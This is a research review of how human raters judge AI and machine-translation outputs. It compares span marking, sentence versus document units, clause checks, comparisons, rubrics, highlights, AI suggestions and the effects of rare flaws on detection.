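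Showing the whole response helps only if the rater can report what she notices. If she has to score each sentence separately, two sentences that give conflicting doses may both get full marks, because neither looks wrong by itself. Omissions cause the same problem, because a summary can leave out something vital even when every sentence in it is accurate.

Judging small units helps raters search more systematically. A rater who gives one overall verdict can stop after the first paragraph, but one who must rate each of 20 sentences has to at least go to each of them, although she could still approve sentences without reading them.

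More verdicts also create more chances for false alarms. Suppose a rater wrongly reports 2% of sound sentences. If her errors are independent, she will report at least one flaw in 33% of sound 20-sentence responses, and a developer who rejects every response with a marked sentence would discard all of these. To keep that figure to 10%, the rater could wrongly report only about one sound sentence in 190.

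### How raters mark spans

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) introduced Scarecrow, a procedure for marking errors in text from the language models of the time. Raters read a one-sentence prompt and a paragraph that continues it. For each problem, they highlight the smallest span that contains it, choose one of ten error types, rate the severity from 1 to 3 and explain the problem in their own words. They can also highlight an antecedent, such as the earlier words that a span repeats.

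Scarecrow has separate error types for facts the rater knows to be wrong and for claims she would have to look up, so a rater who lacks a source can report her doubt without guessing. It also has a type for self-contradiction, but none for missing content other than words missing from a sentence.

Dou and colleagues kept the texts to one paragraph (80 to 145 tokens), partly because longer texts are hard for crowdworkers to assess and introduce errors of larger scope. Few contradictory statements could therefore be as far apart as the two doses. Raters took a median of 212 seconds on a paragraph, and each marked about three spans in it. Reading a paragraph of that length takes less than half a minute, so they spent most of the time finding, labelling and explaining problems.

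Translation researchers use similar procedures. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts highlight each error in a translation, label it as major or minor, and assign it to a category. The main categories include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, as Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, explain. A common way of scoring the result is

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

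This score depends on length. A text with two major errors scores −10, and two copies of it in a row score −20, although the quality is the same.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler procedure called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark error spans as major or minor without categorizing them. With their marks still in view, they then score the whole segment (usually a sentence or paragraph) from 0 to 100. Because they highlight errors only in the translation, they use a special tag for anything the translator left out. Translation raters can check the original text to see what should be there, but someone judging a chatbot's answer often has no such text.

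In a test on English–German translations, the typical rater needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes ESA's greater speed mainly to its lack of error categories.

ESA is now the standard procedure at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the 2025 human evaluation used it for about 18 systems per language pair. The 2026 evaluation produced 561,481 marked spans in 102,060 items, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports that none of the spans has an error type. These data show where raters saw errors and how serious they considered them, but not whether the errors were mistranslations, inconsistencies or clumsy phrases.

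### Marking answers to questions

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, adapted span marking to RLHF. Each rater received a question, some Wikipedia passages, a human-written answer and a model's answer, then worked through these steps:

1. Highlight the shortest span that is irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, in conflict with the passages or impossible to verify from them. For a conflict, enter the number of the passage sentence that proves it.
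2. Look through the passages for information that the answer should have included, and record the sentences that contain it.
3. Rewrite the answer with as few changes as possible to correct the reported problems.

In the second step, raters identify omissions by marking the source passages instead of the answer. This works because the passages limit what a complete answer could contain. Raters found relevant information missing from 75% of the answers.

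The raters had to choose one error type per span and check for irrelevance first, so if a sentence was both irrelevant and false, they reported only the irrelevance. About 76% of the marked spans were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 24% were factual errors. The share of factual errors would probably have been higher without this rule.

Two raters independently marked 300 of the answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues compared the raters' verdicts on larger units. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on how often raters reported each problem in the training data.

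| Problem | Unit | Agreement | Expected by chance | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Factual error | Sentence | 92% | 57% | 0.82 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 63% | 0.60 |

The chance-corrected agreement values run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Raters agreed on completeness slightly more often than on irrelevance, but most answers were incomplete, so much of the agreement on completeness could have come from chance. The estimate for factual errors is probably too high, because the training data left out some sentences that had no factual errors.

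Workers took about six minutes to mark one answer and about as long to compare four answers to a question in pairs. Comparing whole responses was therefore faster per answer, but it did not show what was wrong with any of them.

### How accurate the marks are

For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues hired crowdworkers to mark errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The workers had passed a qualification test and spent an average of 129 seconds on each text. The researchers then checked 108 of the marks for accuracy against the data the texts were based on.

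| Verdict on the mark | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Wrong category | 17 | 16% |
| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Undecidable | 7 | 6% |

About 65% of all marks pointed to real problems, assuming that those in the wrong category did. Workers made 29% of the marks incorrectly, but this is not a false alarm rate, which would be the share of sound items that they marked as flawed. The check also did not measure how many errors the workers missed.

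Kasner and colleagues used the same method as in their check of AI models' marks, where they sampled equally from six error categories. If they did the same here, rare and confusing categories counted for more than they would in ordinary work. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a highlighted span as a confirmed error. Kasner and colleagues also consider span marking poorly suited to omissions and overall style, and recommend combining it with other methods.

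Raters can also notice a flaw without marking it. To check attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing nonsense such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA raters marked the nonsense in 56% of cases and MQM raters in 76%. Yet ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, and the average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6. Many of them probably saw the problem and lowered the score without highlighting it, so a study that counted only highlights would underestimate how many flaws they caught.

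The MQM raters were specialists, while the ESA raters were translators or bilingual speakers, so differences in training as well as procedure may have contributed to the gap between 56% and 76%.

The same person often marks different spans on another day. When MQM raters repeated their work two months later, only 29% of errors overlapped between the two sessions, and 12% also had the same severity and category. The raters were more consistent about whether a segment contained any error, with a consistency of 62%.

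The number of errors marked depends heavily on who the raters are. Two groups using ESA marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment in the same translations. With MQM, raters hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53, while those in the original WMT evaluation marked 3.37. Nobody had a complete list of the real errors, so the raters who marked more may have found more flaws, or they may have needed less evidence to report one.

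Instructions can have a similar effect. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, kept the unit the same but gave raters clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a scale with described steps. Raters then marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took 167 seconds instead of 151. The average gap between different raters' scores also fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. This suggests that the extra marks were not random, but it does not prove that they were correct.

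Agreement looks much higher after researchers combine many marks. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked errors in generated text. Their agreement (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.37 when the researchers compared the marks word by word, and 0.81 when they compared the number of factual errors for each AI system. Raters can therefore agree on which system makes more factual errors while disagreeing about where those errors are. For "misleading" statements, agreement stayed near zero or below even after the researchers combined the marks.

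### When every edit is right but the sentence is wrong

Comparing units of judgment is most informative when the same people use both. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) had three native English speakers judge corrections of student essays both edit by edit and sentence by sentence. They called the resulting dataset SEEDA.

For the edit-based judgements, a rater identified the errors in the student's sentence, decided whether each edit was an improvement, and checked which errors the edits fixed. The researchers then calculated a score

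F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

where P is the share of edits that were good and R the share of errors that they fixed. They used these scores to rank the corrections. For the sentence-based judgements, the raters read the corrected sentences in context and ranked them directly.

One student wrote a garbled sentence about whether someone with a hereditary disease should keep it secret "of infrom their relatives". One system changed this to a question about whether the person should keep the disease secret or inform their relatives. Another changed it to a question about whether the person does keep the disease secret from their relatives. The edit-based ranking placed both corrections first because the rater accepted every edit. The sentence-based ranking placed the second correction last because, although its grammar was fine, it was no longer about what the person should do, which was the point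 of the passage.

| | By edit | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between different raters | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves on repeated items | 0.61 | 0.71 |

These values also correct for chance. When Kobayashi and colleagues compared each rater's edit-based and sentence-based judgements, agreement was 0.36. Raters agreed with themselves far more when they repeated either method, so ordinary inconsistency does not explain the difference.

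The formula may account for some of it. Suppose a sentence has four errors. A system that fixes two of them and changes nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A system that fixes all four but adds one bad edit has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. Both score 0.83, although a reader would probably prefer one to the other. About 27% of the edit-based comparisons ended in ties, compared with 15% of the sentence-based ones.

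The choice of unit mattered much less for ranking whole systems, where agreement between the two methods was 0.83. A developer choosing the best of several systems might therefore use either unit. But the unit can change which of two outputs is judged better, and this is the kind of judgement used to train reward models.

### Sentences and documents in translation

The same question applies to a well-known claim about machine translation. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. A Chinese–English system met this standard when bilingual crowdworkers scored sentences one at a time.

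In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare translations from the same system with human translations of the same news articles. The professionals chose the better version of single sentences and of whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Some saw the Chinese original and judged how well each version conveyed its meaning. Others saw only the English and judged its quality. The table leaves out ties.

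| Share of comparisons won by the human translation | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 46% | 58% |
| Quality of English | 62% | 69% |

When judging meaning, the professionals had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. Läubli and colleagues found likely reasons when they inspected some of the articles. In one, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A rater who saw one of these names on its own might accept it, but the changes are obvious in a six-sentence article.

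A whole article also gives raters more evidence about ordinary errors. If the human translator wins each sentence independently 62% of the time, she should win about 80% of eight-sentence articles just because more of her sentences are better. This could explain the rise from 62% to 69% for the quality of English, though that rise is also small enough to be due to chance. It doesn't explain the result on meaning well, because the human translations won slightly less than half of the single sentences.

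The 2018 system translated each sentence independently, so inconsistent names were a predictable weakness. The effect may differ in size for systems that process the whole document. But the experiment shows that raters can miss a real difference in quality because the unit they judge is too small.

### Seeing a document without judging it

Raters had trouble agreeing on scores for whole documents, so the field settled on showing the full document while asking for a score on each segment. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this compromise captures problems that span several segments.

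Ten professional translators used ESA to judge 3,070 English–Korean translations in three settings. They saw each segment alone, in a document translated by one system, or in a document that combined segments from several systems. In the combined documents, names, levels of politeness and style could change from one segment to the next. Shifts in politeness are especially noticeable in Korean because its grammar marks politeness. Two translators judged every segment in each setting, giving 18,420 judgements.

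| What the translators saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single segments | 85.6 |
| Documents from one system | 86.1 |
| Documents mixed from several systems | 86.9 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones, but all three averages were equivalent within the three-point margin that Kim and colleagues had set in advance. Raters marked about the same number of errors in coherent and mixed documents, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

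The mixture was noticeable, so subtlety does not explain this result. In a separate check, three raters saw 102 pairs of matching passages, one from a single system and one mixed, and were asked which read like the work of a single translator. They chose correctly 87.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues blame the procedure, because people can notice the inconsistency but ESA gives them nowhere to record it. That may be too strong, since ESA raters can highlight any words they consider wrong and so could have marked a name that changed halfway through. Perhaps they did not compare the segments because nobody asked them to, like the readers in *Text validation* who knew the facts but failed to connect them.

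The separate check was also an easier task, because its raters knew to look for inconsistency and had a coherent passage for comparison. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by adding one question about consistency at the end of each mixed document. If raters then reported the problem, they had either noticed it or could find it when prompted, and the per-segment form had failed to collect it.

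The scores of isolated segments predicted 52% of the variation in scores for the mixed documents but only 20% for the coherent ones. Translators apparently judged segments differently when reading them in a coherent document, but the average score changed little.

Läubli and colleagues' raters gave one verdict on each document, and their preferences changed. Kim and colleagues' raters also saw whole documents but gave a verdict on each segment, and the scores stayed the same. The two experiments used different languages, systems and rating methods, so the contrast only suggests that raters of long AI responses need to see the whole response and be asked about it as a whole.

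### Clauses and whole summaries

The benefit of judging small pieces is clearer for factual errors. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people check long summaries against their sources. It reviewed 162 papers and found only 44 in which people had evaluated long summaries. In 37 of those, raters judged the whole summary at once.

Krishna and colleagues compared this with judging one clause at a time. For 120 summaries of short stories and biomedical articles, three raters decided whether the source supported each clause. Each rater's score for a summary was the percentage of clauses they judged to be supported. The table shows the standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

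| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The two methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause-by-clause scores gave more precise estimates. The whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier study with different raters, so any difference in the first row could be due to the raters as well as the method.

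Lower variation does not necessarily mean that raters caught more errors. Suppose that a summary has 24 clauses and that each rater gets 20% of the verdicts wrong at random. The standard deviation of the scores would be

100 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 24) ≈ 8

which is close to the observed values. Yet such a rater would wrongly reject about five clauses in a perfectly accurate summary. The average looks stable because many random errors partly cancel out.

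A separate test suggests raters are better than this. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries by changing a detail such as a name or by reversing the meaning. They mixed these with 50 unaltered clauses, and raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. The test did not include whole-summary judgements, so it does not measure how many of these errors raters would catch when giving one overall score.

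Raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, which would come to roughly 17 minutes for a 24-clause summary. The first five clauses took nearly two minutes each, while raters were getting to know the source, so a developer saves time by giving one person many clauses from the same summary rather than from different ones.

Averaging also treats all clauses as equally important. A medical summary with 23 correct clauses and one dangerous dose scores 96%. A rater judging the whole summary could give the dose its proper weight, but only if they noticed it.

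To reduce the work, Krishna and colleagues tried scoring each summary on a random half of its clauses. These scores ranked the summaries much as scores from all the clauses did, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. Variation between raters rose by 30–40%, about as expected, because halving the number of independent judgements increases the standard deviation of their average by a factor of √2, or 41%.

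Giving each rater a random half of the clauses is less suitable for finding particular flaws. If a summary contains one false clause, a single rater has only a 50% chance of receiving it. With three raters and independently drawn halves, the chance that at least one receives it is 88%. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial checking may fail when errors are rare, but the summarisation systems they tested made many. The method would be riskier with a model that makes one serious error in a long answer. It is even less suitable for finding contradictions, because a rater who receives 12 of 24 clauses has only a 24% chance of seeing both of the clauses that conflict.

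## How comparisons, checklists and highlights direct raters' attention

A rating form affects where raters look as well as what they can report. A side-by-side comparison makes the differences between two outputs easy to see, a checklist directs raters to particular things, and a highlight draws their attention to one part of an output. Each can help raters find some flaws while making others easier to miss.

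### Flaws that two outputs share

If two answers give different years for the same treaty, a rater who doesn't know the right year can still see that at least one answer is wrong, and has a reason to look it up. If both answers give the same wrong year, comparing them gives no hint of the error. Even a rater who knows the right year can't report the error by choosing one answer over the other, because it counts equally against both.

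Comparisons are therefore worst at exposing the errors that a model makes most often. If a share p of a model's answers to a prompt contain an error, and a rater compares two of them drawn at random, the chance that exactly one contains the error is

2p(1 − p)

If two answers are drawn independently, the chance that exactly one contains a given error is 50% for an error that appears in half of all answers, 18% for one that appears in 90%, and 2% for one that appears in 99%. Comparing answers from different models helps, unless the models make the same mistakes.

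In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting raters mark errors in two outputs while comparing them. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time using MQM, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking anything. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways.

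Different systems often make the same error, so Song and colleagues measured how often a translator who marked a shared error in one translation also marked the same words in the other.

| Shared errors marked consistently | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, translations shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| English–German, translations shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Chinese–English, translations not shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% |
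| English–German, translations not shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% |

The weakness of comparisons is that they ask only for a choice, so raters have nowhere to record a flaw that both outputs share. Seeing two translations together did not make translators overlook errors that appeared in both.

The side-by-side display probably explains only part of the improvement. The translators did the single marking in 2023 and the side-by-side marking in 2024, when they had more practice and had already seen the texts. Consistency also rose about half as much for translations that never appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards in general, but practice could have had the same effect.

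In Chinese–English, the translators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side. They had previously put some of these errors in another category. But when Song and colleagues checked 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that the translators had not marked at all the first time. Without a list of the real errors, it is unclear how many of the new marks were correct.

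Choosing between translations without marking them cost about a third less than marking one translation at a time. It also produced more ties (19% in Chinese–English and 16% in English–German, compared with 7% for single marking in both language pairs). A developer cannot tell from a tie whether both translations were good or both had the same flaw.

### Lawyers with and without a checklist

*JudgmentBench* tested comparisons against rubrics, checklists that add or subtract points for each item. The raters were 51 experienced lawyers, and the 30 tasks included drafting a client email about a merger and finding weaknesses in a court motion. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work in six respects, such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis. A lawyer with more than 30 years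 of practice reviewed this approach and considered the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work.

The raters alternated from task to task between scoring three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task and choosing the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Either way, they made three judgements per task.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements favouring the higher-quality answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
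| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling raters | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row and a correlation of about zero in the second. The correlation for comparisons is high partly because it combines many votes. Individual lawyers chose the lower-quality answer a third of the time, but each pair of quality levels received an average of 17 votes per task. If each vote is independently right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 is right 93% of the time, close to the 91% that the pooled comparisons achieved.

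The rubrics did poorly mainly because their items rarely distinguished between the answers. About three quarters of the item-by-item comparisons between answers at different levels were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, most items concerned completeness. For example, an item that awards a point for mentioning a termination fee gives the same point to a passing mention and a careful analysis.

*JudgmentBench* did not plant omissions or other errors, so it measured how well lawyers recovered an order of quality, not how many flaws they caught. Its results therefore don't show that checklists are worse for finding flaws. A checklist lists what an answer should contain, which should help raters notice omissions. *JudgmentBench* also cautions that different rubrics might have done better, and that a rubric, unlike a bare preference, can show why one answer scored higher than another.

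*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that comparisons were faster than direct ratings when eight people judged how well captions matched images. The raters agreed with each other more when comparing. But raters can agree because they notice the same flaw or because they respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as length.

### How much length decided

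Better answers in *JudgmentBench* were nearly always longer. The typical excellent answer had about 1.4 times as many words as the good one and twice as many as the intermediate one. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did.

To find out how much length influenced the choices, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. Each pair kept its excellent answer, but the weaker answer was replaced with a version that was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the original had been shorter. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

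The researchers then split the original advantage into a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q), assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

share of wins before = 50% + Q + L

share of wins after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

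The researchers describe this part as "associated" with length because it may not all be bias. A longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker answers may have changed their quality in other ways. They also warn that they created quality levels by raising or lowering all six qualities together, whereas a real answer might be thorough but imprecise. Comparisons might have less of an advantage with such answers.

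Under the model, the excellent answer would have won 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long, not much better than the 54% for rubrics. This comparison is rough because length may also have raised rubric scores, and the repeat test left out pairs of good and intermediate answers. Still, much of the apparent advantage of comparisons may depend on length, which raters can see without reading the answers.

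The size of the gap in length mattered little. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer 64% of the time when the gap was in the smallest quarter and 66% when it was in the largest. They may have responded to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the intended answer in only 56% of comparisons, perhaps because they were less impressed by length or had a different idea of good legal work.

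### Overall scores and confident wording

An overall score lets raters decide how much each flaw matters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what such scores measured in the output of early chatbots. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Another group used a checklist to mark which of ten types of error each text contained. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

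Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Raters may have missed these errors, or noticed them and not minded much.

Errors in the checklist marks may also explain part of the result. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). If many of the marks for factual errors were wrong, they would predict overall scores poorly even if raters cared a lot about real factual errors.

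Raters' general impressions affected their answers even when they used a checklist. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with responses to other prompts. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither kind of error depends on the prompt, so raters had apparently decided that the response was bad and marked other errors because of it.

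In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, more so in assertive responses and less so in cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written in the models' normal tone, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer.

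Confident wording may have made raters less likely to check a claim, or made them want more evidence before calling it false. Total error counts do not show which explanation is right, because a cautious tone could lead raters to flag more real errors, more correct claims, or both. The researchers' annotations are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing.

Later studies, including Oliveira and colleagues' work on polished wrong answers and the comparison of displays on compar:IA, support the broader point that raters respond to style and presentation. In *JudgmentBench*, a statistical model given only surface features, such as word count, sentence length and number of headings, predicted lawyers' choices better than chance. None of these studies repeated the test of assertive wording, so the size of that effect with current models is uncertain.

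### Highlighting possible errors

Highlights direct attention more precisely than a checklist because they show raters where to look. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment by researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, who wanted to add "friction", small obstacles that make people slow down and think. The participants were 140 research professionals at Accenture (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*).

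Participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

- The control version had no highlights.
- The error version marked possibly false statements in orange and listed information missing from the draft in blue below it.
- The full version also marked text in purple if it matched the prompt and other sources.

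A combination of software and people produced the highlights, so they may have been more accurate than those of a fully automatic tool.

| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Full highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | not significant | 61% |

Participants without highlights also missed more errors than those in the other two groups, by 31% in the first task and 10% in the second. Highlighting text that was probably correct slowed participants down considerably and didn't help them find more omissions. Highlighting errors may have slowed them somewhat too, since a study with about 47 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

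Highlights tripled the detection of omissions, but participants still left nearly half of them unaddressed, even though the missing information was on screen. Some may have left it out on purpose because they didn't think it was worth including.

The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, which could have shown whether highlights distract people from the rest of the text. However, MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate detection rate for these errors. Highlights might make people more suspicious of the whole draft, or lead them to assume that unmarked text is safe.

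A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that raters catch 50% of errors without highlights. With highlights, they catch 90% of marked errors but only 30% of unmarked ones. If the tool marks a share h of all errors, they catch

0.9h + 0.3(1 − h)

Raters catch 78% of errors when the highlighting tool marks 80% of them, a large improvement, but only 42% when it marks 20%, which is fewer than they catch with no tool. The tool makes no difference to how many errors they catch when it marks a third of them. It would also tend to miss errors that look plausible, which are probably the hardest for raters to catch too.

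Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes the MIT researcher Gosline, who took this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation may be that people can correct a sentence because it is highlighted in orange without learning to recognise such errors on their own.

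### Anchoring on a machine's suggestion

Some forms show raters a proposed answer. This can cause anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and do not move far enough from it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators read quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels applied to each. Some worked without suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as answers already selected on the form. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

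| | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 s | 66–79 s |

Annotators took longer when they saw suggestions, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would save time. Some of the extra time probably went to answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

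The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. The majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with a list of them. GPT-4 also seemed much more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

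These labels were matters of interpretation, so the shift does not prove that people accepted errors. Raters had 20 labels to consider, and a suggestion could have reminded them of one that fit but that they had overlooked. The result does show that agreement among assisted raters is weak evidence of accuracy, because raters who see the same suggestion are not judging independently.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying the definitions in the instructions.

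Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they reported an error. These participants reported fewer errors than the others, missed more real errors and raised fewer false alarms, as would be expected if they needed stronger evidence before reporting an error. Overall accuracy changed little. Requiring raters to explain every flaw may therefore lead them to report fewer flaws, as the climate raters' slower negative ratings also suggested.

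People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Sceptics more often reported correct figures as wrong, but they were more accurate overall. People checked the remaining figures in much the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot show how many errors people would have made reading the tables on their own.

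### Seeing the verdict before checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) ran ten experiments comparing ways an AI could help people rate whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and selected evidence. Showing only the evidence also gave the best results when the researchers combined human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence.

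Explanations can reduce checking too. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts judged claims with the help of an AI's verdict and could open the evidence behind it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that they opened the evidence less often when the AI also gave an explanation, although they turned to it when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Their confidence was a poor warning of mistakes, averaging about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.7 when it was wrong.

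Together, these results support the claim that showing a verdict weakens independent checking. They are weaker evidence about the effect of showing it *first*, because the comparisons were between different kinds of help, not between seeing the same verdict before and after making a judgement. Asking raters to record their own answer before seeing the AI's would at least preserve an independent judgement, though it would take longer.

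Relying on an AI can raise a rater's overall accuracy while making her less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose that an AI judges 90% of answers correctly and that a rater working alone judges 75% correctly, whether or not the AI is right. If she copies the AI's verdict half the time and checks the other answers herself, her accuracy rises to 82.5%, but she catches only 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 75% when she works alone.

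## Rare flaws, early stopping and fatigue over a working session

A rater judges hundreds of outputs in a row, and the earlier ones can affect how she judges the later ones. If nearly all of them have been sound, she may need stronger evidence to call the next one flawed. She may also get tired, or stop checking an output once she has found one flaw in it.

### When flaws are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers detected about 93% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but only 70% when 1% did, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Misses therefore rose about fourfold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in radiologists, airport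 screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

Some of this is what an ideal rater would do. If a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally costly, and a share p of responses is flawed, the criterion that minimises mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The table applies this to a rater with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5.

| | Half of responses flawed | 5% of responses flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion (c) | 0 | 1.96 |
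| Hit rate | 77% | 11% |
| False alarm rate | 23% | 0.3% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 responses | 227 | 48 |

If the rater kept c at zero when only 5% of responses were flawed, she would catch 39 of the 50 flawed responses in every 1,000 but also wrongly report 215 sound ones. With the stricter criterion, she would catch 6 and wrongly report 3. Someone who approved everything without reading would make 50 mistakes, hardly more than the ideal rater's 48. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to check raters when flaws are rare.

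A missed flaw and a false alarm are seldom equally harmful. If missing a flaw is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion for the 5% case returns to zero. A rater who tries to be right as often as possible will then let far too many flaws through.

Real searchers also become stricter about what they report when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches in which 40–60% of trials had a target and searches in which 1–30% did. The criterion averaged 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while d′ did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies, a possible sign of publication bias.

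The shift was about one standard deviation larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback made it obvious how rare the targets were. Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect can reverse in tasks where people sort items into categories, because people start to include borderline examples of a category as clear ones become rare. A rater who grades responses as acceptable or unacceptable might begin objecting to milder problems as the serious ones disappear. In search tasks, withholding feedback has weakened the effect but not reliably reversed it.

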